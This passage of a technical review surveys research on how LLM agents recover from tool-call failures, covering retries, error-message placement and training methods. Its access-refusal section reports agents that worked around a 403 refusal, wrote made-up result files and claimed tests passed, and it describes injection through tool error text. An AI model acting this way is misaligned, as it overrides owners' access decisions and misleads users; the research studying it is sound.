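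Tests on AIME 2024 supported the limits of two turns and two restarts. Raising either limit improved accuracy at first and then reduced it. The researchers also tried replacing the fixed limits with a second copy of the model, which judged whether the first was likely to repair its error. This lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 69.5%, apparently because the judge stopped repair attempts too early.

All three rules start from an error message, so they do nothing about a program that runs and prints the wrong number. They would also be risky for the hotel agent's booking, because deleting a timed-out request from the context would remove the only sign that the user might already have a room. A developer who uses PruneTIR with such tools should keep a separate record of every attempt that could have had a side effect.

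### Where the gains run out

Programming tools show a similar decline over a longer series of attempts. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, ran four existing repair tools and a simple chat-style loop with three inexpensive models, allowing up to ten repairs per task. They tested one of the tools, OpenCodeInterpreter, in two versions. The table shows how much each repair raised the number of completed tasks, compared with the number before it:

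| Tool and task | 1st repair | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-style loop, writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in first prompt | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
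| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three or four repairs bring most of the benefit. With a limit of four, most of these tools would have lost very little, but the chat-style loop gained roughly another 12% from its fifth to tenth repairs. The right limit therefore depends on the tool, and a developer can find it by recording how many tasks each round completes.

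The two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter show why a large gain from the first repair can be misleading. They differ mainly in whether the model sees the tests before it writes any code. When the model didn't see the tests first, the first repair increased the number of completed tasks almost tenfold, because it gave the model information that the developer could have provided at the start.

In these tools, a failed check starts each repair, so the loop stops once the program passes. If the model decides whether something is wrong, the loop may never stop. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked two small models to find and fix bugs in short C++ programs, some of which were already correct. The models had no access to test results or their earlier changes.

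When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made one small edit at a time to programs that began correct, it broke 29.3% of correct versions per round and repaired only 6.2% of broken ones. Some runs ended in an endless cycle. In one, the model changed a length from "l - k + 1" to "l - k" because it thought the first was wrong, then changed it back in the next round for the opposite reason. Rewriting the whole file caused fewer cycles. For programs that began with a bug, it repaired 10.1% of broken versions per round and damaged 7.3% of correct ones.

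Larger models, or models that can see the history of their edits, might well behave better, but the experiment isolates the danger of asking a model to correct work that may already be right.

### When another round of self-correction helps

Whether such a round is worthwhile depends on how many answers are already right. Let *a* be the share of correct answers before the round. Let *c* be the correction rate, the share of wrong answers that the model makes right, and let *e* be the error-introduction rate, the share of right answers that it makes wrong. After the round, the share of correct answers is:

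a′ = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)c

Subtracting *a* gives the change:

a′ − a = (1 − a)c − a·e

The round helps only if this is above zero, so (1 − a)c has to be larger than a·e. Dividing both sides by e(1 − a) gives the condition:

c/e > a/(1 − a)

If a model starts at 50% accuracy, revising its answers raises accuracy when it corrects wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. At 90%, it has nine right answers for every wrong one, so it must correct wrong answers at more than nine times the rate it spoils right ones. A model that spoils 2% of its right answers would have to correct more than 18% of its wrong ones.

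Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, work out what happens over many rounds. If both rates stay constant, accuracy moves towards a ceiling that doesn't depend on where it started:

ceiling = c/(c + e)

Suppose that in each round of correction, a model fixes 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. Repeated rounds then move its accuracy towards 80%, wherever it starts. From 60%, accuracy rises to 65% after the first round and about 69% after the second. From 90%, it falls to 87.5% after the first round. If the model never spoiled a right answer, its accuracy would approach 100%.

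Yang and colleagues found that this formula fitted well with the results of five rounds for eight models on eight sets of questions. The models are now old, and the researchers only repeated each question. In other settings the correction rate may fall over time, because the errors that remain after several rounds are likely to be harder to correct.

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, apply the condition to newer models on mathematics and general reasoning questions. Self-correction raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, and it made no difference for o4-mini. The other models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. To avoid a loss, a model needed an error-introduction rate below about 0.5%. A prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing it cut this rate from 2% to zero. Self-correction then raised accuracy by 0.2 points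 instead of lowering it by 6.2, though the prompt hardly helped the model find new right answers.

For a tool-using agent, *a* is the accuracy of the answers that the software sends back for correction, which may be very different from the agent's overall accuracy. If the software sends back only programs that crashed, *a* is zero, because none of them returned an answer. With no correct answers to spoil, any chance of a correction raises accuracy, although the extra round takes time. If a reviewer model rejects 16 wrong calls and 49 correct ones, as in the earlier example, *a* is about 75%. To raise accuracy, the agent then has to correct wrong calls at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

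The same condition applies to the booking that timed out, where *a* is the chance that the hotel has already made it. A plain retry fixes nearly every missing booking and duplicates nearly every existing one, so *c* and *e* are both close to 1. Even if a double booking is no worse than a missing one, the retry helps only when *a* is below one half. With an idempotency key, *e* falls to zero and the retry is worthwhile whatever the value of *a*.

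## What should the model be shown after a call fails?

Even when a retry is safe, the model may not attempt one. Whether it does can depend on what the surrounding software shows it about the failure. If the exchange-rate service returns error 503, the software can leave the error in the tool result, repeat it in a separate message, add a sentence of advice, or delete the failed call.

### The same error in different places

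Woo and colleagues kept the error text the same and changed how the model received it. In their first study, six open models used tools that only looked up information, such as flight times and parcel deliveries. Each of the 60 scenarios contained one failed call and ran in three versions, with a transient, a fixable or an unrecoverable error.

In some versions, the error stayed in the tool result. In others, the software deleted the failed call and its result, and described both in a note at the end of the user's message. Half of the versions also had a sentence of guidance, which told the model to repeat the call, to correct it, or to stop and tell the user. The table shows how often the next action was the right one, averaged over the six models:

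| What the model saw | Transient: repeated the call | Fixable: corrected the call | Unrecoverable: stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the tool result | 35% | 47% | 84% |
| Error in the tool result, with guidance | 62% | 94% | 85% |
| Note in the user's message | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Note in the user's message, with guidance | 100% | 100% | 83% |

When a transient error stayed in the tool result without guidance, five of the six models retried the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them, Qwen3-8B, never did, so they often gave up on calls that would have worked. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, retried in 98% of cases, but it also kept calling after unrecoverable errors and stopped in only one case out of 60.

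Because the guidance states the right action, a model can score high by following it without being able to diagnose the error. Comparing the two rows with guidance is a fairer test of where to put the advice, because the advice is identical. On transient errors, Qwen3-8B scored 8% with the advice in the tool result and 100% with it in the note.

The note was harmful without guidance. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B had always stopped after an unrecoverable error in the tool result, but with the bare note, Qwen2.5-7B stopped in only 30% of cases and Qwen3-8B in only 60%.

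The apparent source of a text also matters in reasoning tasks. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) showed models a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96. They kept its wording the same but presented it as the model's own reasoning, a user message, a tool result or a stored memory, and each time asked the model to check its work. When the step appeared outside the model's own reasoning, the share of replies that explicitly rejected it rose by 23 to 93 percentage points, with a significant gain in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject. The final answers barely changed, because the models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong step.

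The tool role was the least dependable of these. For Llama-3.3-70B on mathematics, presenting the step as a user message added 60 points, compared with only 3 as a tool result. This fits the finding that models act on an error more readily when it appears in a user message.

That extra influence is also a security risk. If the software copies a tool's error text into a user message, anyone who controls the tool can write instructions there, and the model may treat them as the user's. Woo and colleagues point out this risk but didn't test it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of a false claim rose from 3.3% to 70% when one added sentence told it to treat a stored memory as true and not verify it. A safer note would use the software's own description of the error code, though it would lose any useful detail in the original message.

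### Keeping the failed call in view

In the first study, moving the error also meant deleting the failed call, so the results couldn't show which change mattered. Woo and colleagues separated the two changes in a second study, which used new scenarios and 13 open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. One new version kept the failed call and its error, then added the note, with guidance, in a new user message.

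After an unrecoverable error, Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the original record. When the software deleted the failed call and added a note to the user's earlier message saying that trying again couldn't help, the model stopped in 2% of cases. When the software kept the call and put the same note in a new message, the model stopped in 100%.

Llama-3.1-8B stopped calling tools in 98% of cases when the software kept the failed call and added a new message. It never stopped when the software deleted the call, even if the software put a note in a separate new message. Stronger wording didn't help either. In a follow-up to the first study, the model kept calling tools in all 60 cases when told "Do not call any tool again", but stopped in 59 when a new user message followed the failed call. The researchers don't know what inside the model causes this.

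Most other models performed about the same whether the failed call was kept or deleted. Without the two Llama models, the average difference was at most 0.2 points, though Qwen2.5-7B did 2.8 points better with deletion. Keeping the call and adding a message is therefore a sensible default for software that has to work with many models, but a developer who uses only one should test it on that model.

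The scenarios were artificial, so the researchers also inserted errors at 30 points in recorded sessions of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent. These are the shares of correct next actions for the two models they tested:

| What the model saw | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original record | 21% | 23% |
| Failed call deleted, note with guidance | 51% | 46% |
| Failed call kept, note with guidance | 56% | 58% |

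The note clearly helped. The evidence for keeping the failed call is weaker, since only the 12-point difference for Qwen3.6-27B was statistically significant. The scoring also counted a reply with several calls as correct if any one of them was right. Under a stricter rule, that difference shrinks to about 7 points, which could be due to chance.

### From the next call to the whole task

Woo and colleagues then built the second method, which keeps the call and adds a new message, into the software that runs the model. In this third study, the software had to recognise failures itself by looking for error flags and standard error wording. It sorted each failure by kind and added no message if the kind was unclear.

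On ToolMaze's explicit errors, this layer raised success by 14.2 points for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for two larger ones. Each cell gives the success rate without the layer, then with it:

| Fault | 7–8 billion parameters | 32–70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% → 60.0% | 83.0% → 86.0% |
| Transient | 2.7% → 28.3% | 45.0% → 55.0% |
| Permanent | 48.3% → 51.0% | 51.0% → 62.0% |

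These tasks come from ToolMaze's first level, so success after a permanent fault means only that the agent stopped at the right point.

The layer gave correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. It gave none for 66.3% and wrong guidance for 3.9%, where it treated permanent errors as transient. For comparison, the researchers gave the agent's software the exact fault they had inserted. This raised success by another 16.8 points for the smaller models and 18.5 for the larger ones, even though this version put its guidance in the tool result, where guidance had worked less well before. This suggests that identifying the error correctly matters more than where the guidance appears.

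The tool's developer often has that knowledge. A tool could label its own errors as transient, fixable or unrecoverable, and the agent's software could turn the label into a note. Woo and colleagues propose a similar division of work but haven't measured it. After any error it classes as transient, their layer sends the model a message that a retry should succeed. That would be bad advice for a hotel booking that timed out, so the label should also indicate whether repeating the call is safe.

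The same layer had no measurable effect on scores in Loud/Quiet, the benchmark from Kraishan's study of how often agents notice faults. The benchmark has 24 tasks in simulated settings such as a file system, a trading account and a travel service, each with several successive user requests. Each run contains one fault, which can be a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed argument or a plausible wrong value. With the layer, the score on explicit errors changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones.

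The faults may have done little harm for the layer to undo. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and the missing tool was the only fault that clearly lowered recovery below that, to 39.9%. The layer treats a missing tool as ambiguous and gives no guidance for it. Woo and colleagues add that correcting a single step may not change how a long task ends.

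Kraishan's results also show that reacting to a fault doesn't always lead to recovery. In three pairs of models, the reasoning version flagged the fault 9.3 points less often than the ordinary version. It changed its next action after a fault 10.4 points more often, but recovered no more often.

### What the error message should contain

Guidance tells the model what kind of action to take. An error message can go further and list the options that would work. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested this on 50 small text-adventure games. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, such as opening a chest and taking an object. If a command was impossible, a checker returned a message and the model wrote a new plan, up to four plans in all. These are the numbers of games each model won:

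| Message after an impossible command | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The number of the command that failed | 14 | 8 |
| Its position and text | 18 | 9 |
| The same, with a list of possible commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, with the list, in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the list, and the format made no clear difference. When the message gave only the number of the failed command, the models won no more often with eight attempts than with four on 15 of the games. Panthi and Abdelfattah similarly found that a list of alternative tools helped with silent failures, while a bare warning didn't.

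The games suit this kind of message unusually well. The checker has access to every possible command, and each game takes only two steps to win, so a list of up to 12 commands probably often contains the next step. An exchange-rate service can also list the currency codes it accepts, but that list doesn't show which one the user needs.

Some services could suggest a correction when a call fails. *Self-Reflective APIs* (Canedo and Chethan, 2026) compared three kinds of error response over 270 attempts, according to a blog summary of the paper. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 10.0% of its tasks with a generic message, 60.0% with an explanation of each broken rule, and 96.7% with suggested replacement values in labelled fields. The corresponding rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 16.7%, 46.7% and 86.7%. The gain for GPT-4o-mini wasn't statistically significant.

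The summary credits the structured format, but only the structured response contained the replacement values, so the test can't separate the effect of the format from that of the values. Ray and Goyal did separate the two effects, and their results suggest that the values matter more.

A suggested value can also be wrong for the user. In one example from the summary, a recipe service rejects coconut milk in a French dish and suggests crème fraîche. The corrected request passes the service's checks, but the recipe is wrong for a user who avoids dairy. The agent should check a suggestion against the user's request before accepting it.

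### The dispute over failed attempts

Developers disagree about whether to keep failed calls in the context. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, a post about building the agent Manus, favours keeping them. As Woo and colleagues summarise the argument, the model needs to see evidence of the failure so that it stops repeating the action. Leaving earlier text unchanged also lets the computer reuse its previous work on that text. At the next call, however, Woo and colleagues found that keeping the failed exchange took slightly more computation than deleting it, so any reduction would have to come later.

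The opposing worry is that a model copies what it sees. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Let *c* be a call that fails. The corrective gain, G, compares how likely the model is to write *c* before and after the failure enters its context:

G = log P(*c* | context before the call) − log P(*c* | the same context plus *c* and its error message)

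G is positive when the error message makes the model less likely to repeat the failed call. On average, G was negative in all six models. The record of the failure made each token of the failed call about 2.8 times as likely. Among four possible calls, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't say whether the call had worked. 83% of the effect remained, so the main cause was the text of the call rather than a misunderstanding of the error. Telling the model not to repeat a failed call made no measurable difference to the probability. Replacing the call with a short description written by the software removed 76% of the effect.

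Deleting the failed attempt might seem even better, but it was the worst option when Qwen2.5-0.5B worked through 24 tasks by itself:

| What the software did after a failure | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failed call | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and error | 31% | 42% |
| Also told the model not to repeat it | 24% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 16% | 33% |
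| Deleted the attempt | 80% | 33% |
| Kept the record but blocked exact repeats | 8% | 42% |

The model always chose its most likely token, so deleting the failed call restored the earlier context and usually led the model to make the same call again. But the model didn't solve more tasks when it repeated itself less. In one run with exact repeats blocked, it kept making the same faulty call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument.

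These findings don't carry over directly to larger models. Woo and colleagues calculated the same measure for most of their models and found an average of about +0.5 per token, compared with Gumaan's −1 or so. The record made the failed call more likely in only about 12% of cases. The tasks differed, so model size may not fully explain the difference, but Gumaan also found a weaker effect in the larger models of each family.

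Long failed attempts at reasoning can still make larger models less accurate. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a complete but wrong solution and asked them to check it before solving the problem again. Accuracy was typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower than when the models started fresh. On a set of difficult competition problems from 2025, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 18.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 87.5% to 81.7%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't remove the effect.

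In a number puzzle, the new attempts also resembled the wrong one in structure. But a wrong solution several pages long gives a model far more to imitate than a short call with an error message, so the experiment by Cheng and colleagues is better evidence against keeping long failed reasoning in the context than against keeping a single 503 error.

*Why Retrying Fails* recommends always clearing the context before a retry, but its real-world evidence is weak. It cites a coding agent that solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, three would have solved 98.6%, and the paper attributes the shortfall to failed attempts left in the context.

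Two other agents in the same paper started every attempt afresh, with no earlier failures in context, and fell even further short of the success rate expected from independent attempts. One solved 49.5% of tasks within five attempts, against an expected 86.7%. The paper attributes this gap to some tasks being hard on every attempt, which could also explain the first agent's shortfall.

Much of the disagreement arises from when the software removes a failed call. In PruneTIR, Zhang and colleagues normally remove it only after a successful repair, when the model no longer needs the error to choose its next action. The deletion that stopped the Llama models from giving up happened before they chose their next action, when they still needed the error.

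When PruneTIR restarts a stuck model, it deletes failed calls before the next attempt. The new call can still differ from the old one because PruneTIR samples the model's tokens with some randomness. Gumaan's small model ran without this randomness.

For tools without side effects, this suggests keeping a failed call in the context for the next decision, removing it after a successful repair, and restarting from an earlier point if several repairs fail. No study has compared this whole sequence with simpler rules across many models. If the model always picks its most likely token, the restarted run will probably end the same way unless the model is given a short description of what failed.

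### When access is refused

When a service refuses access with error 403, an agent that finds another way to the same data may be overriding a deliberate decision. Only the user or the service's owner can decide whether the agent should have access, so the agent has to report the refusal. It may still use a different source that is open to it. For example, if an exchange-rate service requires a subscription, the hotel agent can look up the rate on a central bank's public website.

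Woo and colleagues tested how Qwen Code responds when a service refuses access, using six small programming tasks. In each, the agent had to fetch data from a service, write the results to a file and run tests on the file. The service always refused, with a message that it required an access token, so any result file the agent produced was made up.

| Model and set-up | Reported the problem | Requests per run | Wrote a made-up file |
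|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without the layer | 4 of 6 (67%) | 7.7 | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Qwen3-32B, without the layer | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3.8 | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Both models, with the layer | 12 of 12 | 1 | 0 of 12 |

The layer's note told the model that neither retrying nor changing the arguments would help and that it should tell the user what had happened. The experiment therefore shows that these models follow a clear instruction to report, not that they understand refusals better. The experiment was also small, testing one agent and two fairly old models.

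Only three of the 12 runs without the layer ended with a clear report of the error. The table suggests a better result because the researchers counted reports by searching for keywords. When they read the seven final messages the search had counted, one said that the tests had passed after the agent added an authorization header, and another only listed possible causes. Two more reported the error but left a made-up file behind.

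In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

The agent's software records every request, so a developer doesn't have to rely on the model's final message. The software can reject a result file if the service never returned any data. It can also pass the refusal straight to the user, whatever the model writes.

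## Can training teach a model to recover from tool failures?

A model that learned to recover from errors would depend less on guidance from the software around it. Recovery seems to improve only slowly with model size, so several groups have tried to train the skill directly.

### What clean demonstrations leave out

Developers often teach tool use by supervised fine-tuning. They collect records of completed tasks and adjust the model so that each recorded step becomes more likely, given the text before it. In the notation used earlier, training minimises this quantity over all steps in all examples:

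loss = −(sum of log P(rₖ, cₖ | q ⊕ τₖ₋₁))

If every tool call in the training data succeeded, the data contains no error messages, so training on it never directly adjusts what the model writes after one. For example, in hotel booking records where every call succeeded, the agent always gets an exchange rate and then multiplies by it. A model that has learned only this pattern may respond to a 503 error by giving up or inventing a rate.

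The model's own mistakes create a similar gap. *SENTINEL* (2026) points out that supervised training teaches a model to imitate another agent's steps, so the model doesn't learn from the situations its own actions create. For example, if the other agent always writes dates in the right format, the training examples don't show what to do when a service rejects a date.

The effect can be large. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, replaced the result of a model's first call with an error, such as a timeout, and checked whether its next call was correct. The standard version of Qwen2.5-3B succeeded in about 37% of cases. After supervised training on clean examples, the figure was about 2%, although accuracy without faults was around 60% for both versions. (Both figures are the accuracy without faults minus the reported drop.)

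*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) compares clean and recovery examples more directly, using agents that operate computer programs. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on successful runs and another on recoveries, with the same amount of text from the same workflows. The score for recognising errors rose from 19.9% to 23.6% with the successful runs and to 35.2% with the recoveries. On tasks that began without an error, the copy trained on recoveries also succeeded within three attempts more often, in 24.5% of cases compared with 13.8%. But the agent still struggled to recover completely when it took over late in a failed run.

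### Training on recorded recoveries

In *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models via Meta-Verification and Reflection Learning*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) build such examples for Tool-MVR from verified solutions. They pick a random step in a solution, sample several possible next calls and keep those that fail. GPT-4 then writes a reflection explaining the failure and how to fix it, and the verified solution supplies the correct call. For example, if a weather service rejects "December 25, 2024", the reflection notes the required format and the corrected call uses "2024-12-25".

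The loss for these examples is:

loss = −(sum of log P(reflection, corrected call | history, wrong call, tool's response))

The wrong call stays in the context, but the model isn't trained to produce it, so training doesn't reward the mistake. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) also keeps failed calls in the history and leaves them out of the loss.

Ma and colleagues used 3,625 error corrections and 11,765 verified solutions. They tested the result on 910 cases that each contain a planted mistake:

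| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 35.4% |
| ToolLLM, trained on the older ToolBench data | 9.1% |
| Trained on verified solutions only | 50.4% |
| Tool-MVR, with error corrections added | 58.9% |

The error corrections account for only 8.5 points of the headline difference between 58.9% and 9.1%. Ma and colleagues attribute ToolLLM's poor result to training on successes alone, but they also found faults in 74.4% of ToolBench's call sequences, and the model trained on verified solutions did much better than the standard one. Bad demonstrations therefore probably caused much of the poor result.

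The error corrections improved results by about 13 points on multi-tool tasks similar to the training data and by 7 to 8 points on less familiar single-tool tasks. They also raised the completion rate on ordinary tasks from 76.2% to 83.8%, so better recovery didn't make normal tool use worse.

Polyakov, Alimova and colleagues (2025), in *ToolReflection*, use the model's own mistakes. They run a model on existing tasks, save the calls that cause errors, and combine each one with the tool's message and the correct call. The model then trains on these examples together with ordinary ones. One test had 89 requests for five real tools that were new to the model, with no usage examples in their descriptions:

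| Training data | Correct on first attempt | Correct within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Without error corrections | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| With error corrections | 44.9% | 62.9% |

Without the corrections, the model gained nothing from its second and third attempts. With them, it could learn from an error message that a unit converter accepts "Pa" but not "Pascals". The original test with unfamiliar tools had no real tools to return errors, and accuracy there was slightly lower with the corrections (94.3% compared with 95.7%).

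Vicuna-13B, now an old model, corrected 93% of badly formatted calls but only 46% of wrong argument values, for which the error message was often little help. The share of requests that ended in a wrong call that raised no error rose from 9% to 12%, a difference of only about three requests.

In a separate test of 100 tasks with several dependent steps, training a smaller model on error corrections raised its success rate only from 13% to 17%. In 28 tasks, the trained model recognised the error in its reasoning but failed to correct it. Another 45 failed without any error message, and Polyakov and colleagues didn't design the method to handle such failures.

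### PALADIN

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) worked on a larger scale and focused on tool failures. They inserted timeouts, server errors, malformed data and other faults into existing records of tool use. GPT-5 wrote a continuation for each, such as waiting and retrying, switching tools, or stopping with an explanation. The final dataset has more than 50,000 trajectories, about 80% of which contain failures. Training gives extra weight to the text that describes the recovery.

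When a failure occurs at run time, the software also searches a bank of more than 55 example failures for the most similar one and supplies the action recommended for it. The table gives recovery rates on the main benchmark. The second column shows results for an agent that lacked this training but had a reviewer model that could usually look up suitable recovery actions.

| Model | Standard | With reviewer | PALADIN training only | PALADIN training and example bank |
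|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 76.3% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.7% | 81.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 89.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 63.4% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Training alone raised recovery by 27 to 38 points, but the reviewer with its list of actions did better for all four models. A developer who can't retrain a model could therefore still get much of the benefit.

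The absolute figures are less trustworthy because GPT-5 wrote the training examples, simulated the tools and graded the recoveries. A model that has learned GPT-5's way of handling errors may get higher grades from GPT-5. The evidence that the skill carries over to new kinds of error is also weak. The paper's recovery rates on unseen errors for the same four models match those in the last column to the first decimal place, so they appear to be the same results rather than a separate test.

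Vuddanti and colleagues report that models trained on the failures without the written recoveries tended to retry once and did not recognize when to change their plan or switch tools. Models therefore seem to learn more from the recoveries than just to keep trying. On unfamiliar tools, models still handled malformed data well but had more trouble with authentication and with results spread over several pages.

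A model can also learn bad habits from such examples. PALADIN recommends retrying after a timeout, with increasingly long waits, which could lead an agent to book a second hotel room if the first request had gone through.

### Turning failures into new practice problems

In reinforcement learning, the model practises by attempting tasks itself, and a program scores the attempts. One common method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times. It then compares each attempt's reward *R* with the others:

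A = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If all the attempts fail with the same score, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A negative *A* discourages the failed call but doesn't show the model what to do next.

*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second round of practice to training. When an attempt fails, the method appends an error message to the full record of that attempt, and the model makes several more attempts from there. Usually some succeed and others fail, so the scores differ and the model can learn from them. The mistakes come from the model's recent attempts, so the practice stays relevant as the model improves.

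For badly formatted calls, the error message follows fixed rules. For other mistakes, a second model compares the failed call with the correct one and writes the message. The message isn't supposed to reveal the answer, and two human reviewers judged that 96 of 100 sampled messages didn't. However, the paper's example of an acceptable message, "parameter status expects value OPEN", contains the correct value.

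Training used only 630 examples. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 28.75% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 42.75% |
| Fission-GRPO, same general message for every error | 44.00% |
| Fission-GRPO, specific messages | 46.75% |

Compared with ordinary GRPO, the full method raised recovery after an error by 5.7 points on average and success without any error by 1.75 points. It also outperformed GRPO when both had the same number of training updates. Practising from failed calls helps a little on its own, but most of the gain depends on informative error messages.

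The improvement carried over to other tools. On five sets of customer-service tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 2.5 to 12.2 points higher with this training than with ordinary GRPO. In one published example, the trained model diagnosed the failure by searching for a missing file before trying again, while the standard model kept repeating invalid calls. One example can't show how often the trained model does this.

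The method does not cover silent errors. During training, a call with a plausible but wrong value gets an error message because the software can check it against the right answer. A real hotel service would accept a booking for the wrong month without returning an error.

### Does the model learn to diagnose or only to retry?

Zhou and colleagues varied the practice tasks instead of adding failures to them. Their approach, domain randomization, comes from robotics, where training in many simulated conditions makes real conditions more likely to be familiar. They changed about 4,000 examples in 16 ways, such as adding typing errors to requests, duplicating tool names and making tool descriptions misleading. They left out errors that occur when a tool runs, to test whether the training would still help with those.

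Training did teach a model to recover from tool failures in one study, which compared two copies of Qwen2.5-3B. Both were trained with the same reinforcement learning method, one on clean examples and the other on varied ones. The test covered six kinds of runtime error on 199 tasks each, or 1,194 cases. The counts of wrong and missing calls for the copy trained on varied examples were calculated from the published percentages.

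| Failures after a runtime error | Clean examples | Varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong call | 428 (53.0%) | 462 (65.8%) |
| No call | 380 (47.0%) | 240 (34.2%) |
| Total | 808 | 702 |

Without faults, both copies were about 64% accurate. The whole improvement came from giving up less often. Missing calls fell by 140, while wrong calls rose by 34. Zhou and colleagues also attribute the gain to more persistent retrying.

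The test gives credit only for another correct call, even after a 401 or 403 error, when a sensible agent would often stop and report the problem. It therefore can't distinguish good judgement from persistence.

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning encourages models to keep exploring. When a tool's response redirected them, models trained this way scored above 0.86 on a measure of active exploration, while those with supervised training scored close to zero. But models that explore more don't always solve more tasks. In a test where only the format of the results changed, a reinforcement-trained model was right in 57% of cases and a supervised one in 82%.

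To make retrying insufficient, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, trained Qwen3-4B on three kinds of task. In some, trying the same tool again could work. In others, the agent had to switch to a different tool, and in the rest no route was left. The reward fell to zero if the agent made the same call four or more times. They also gave some models a memory, a text listing alternative tools, rules for recovery and how often runs had recovered from each error. These are the shares of 402 new retail tasks completed:

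| Version of Qwen3-4B | No faults | With faults |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| Memory | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| Reinforcement learning and memory | 63.9% | 40.8% |

Training helped without harming ordinary performance, but the memory helped more. This agrees with the PALADIN results. However, the software updated the memory after each test task with whether the agent had succeeded, an advantage that real systems often lack. Without memory, the trained model gained only 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on the Berkeley benchmark, so most of what it learned was specific to the retail tools.

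Chen and colleagues gave no reward for correctly stopping when a task was impossible, because that might have taught the model to stop too early. Their tests also leave out impossible tasks, so they don't show whether the model learned when to give up.

### More realistic faults

The largest recent effort, *Agent-Reflex* (2026), combines both kinds of training. Dong, Yang and colleagues collected 177,700 tool results from nine benchmarks and found errors in 24,510 of them (about 14%). They sorted these errors into eight types and inserted them into 557 simulated environments based on popular real services.

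The supervised stage trains the model to continue from its first mistake, restart the task with a better plan, or respond to a user's correction. Hints help it produce good examples of the first two, but the researchers delete the hints before training, so the model must learn to recover without them. It then practises on a mixture of clean and faulty runs. Qwen3-8B reached an average score of 58.6 on five tool-use benchmarks, but only 29.1 on AgentNoiseBench, which tests agents under unreliable conditions.

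A collection of reported errors can't include wrong values that nobody noticed, such as an exchange rate of 0.0625. Chen and colleagues did include incomplete, outdated and false data in their training, and found that reinforcement learning increased the memory's benefit more for false data than for several explicit errors. This is encouraging, but the false values in their environment appeared at random, so a second call would often return the right one. A model trained this way can learn to repeat suspicious lookups, which won't help when every call returns the same wrong value.

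## What would a complete error-prevention design contain, and how would it be tested?

Training leaves many failures unrecovered, so the software around the model still needs safeguards at every stage of a call. A complete design would handle the hotel agent's booking like this:

1. Before the call runs, the software compares it with the tool list and the schema and tests its preconditions, such as a known total of at most €300. A second model can also compare the booking with the user's request.
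2. The software writes the planned booking to a log outside the model's context, attaches an idempotency key and sends the request.
3. If the hotel returns an error or doesn't reply, the software classes the failure as transient, fixable, unrecoverable or ambiguous. For a booking, a timeout counts as ambiguous.
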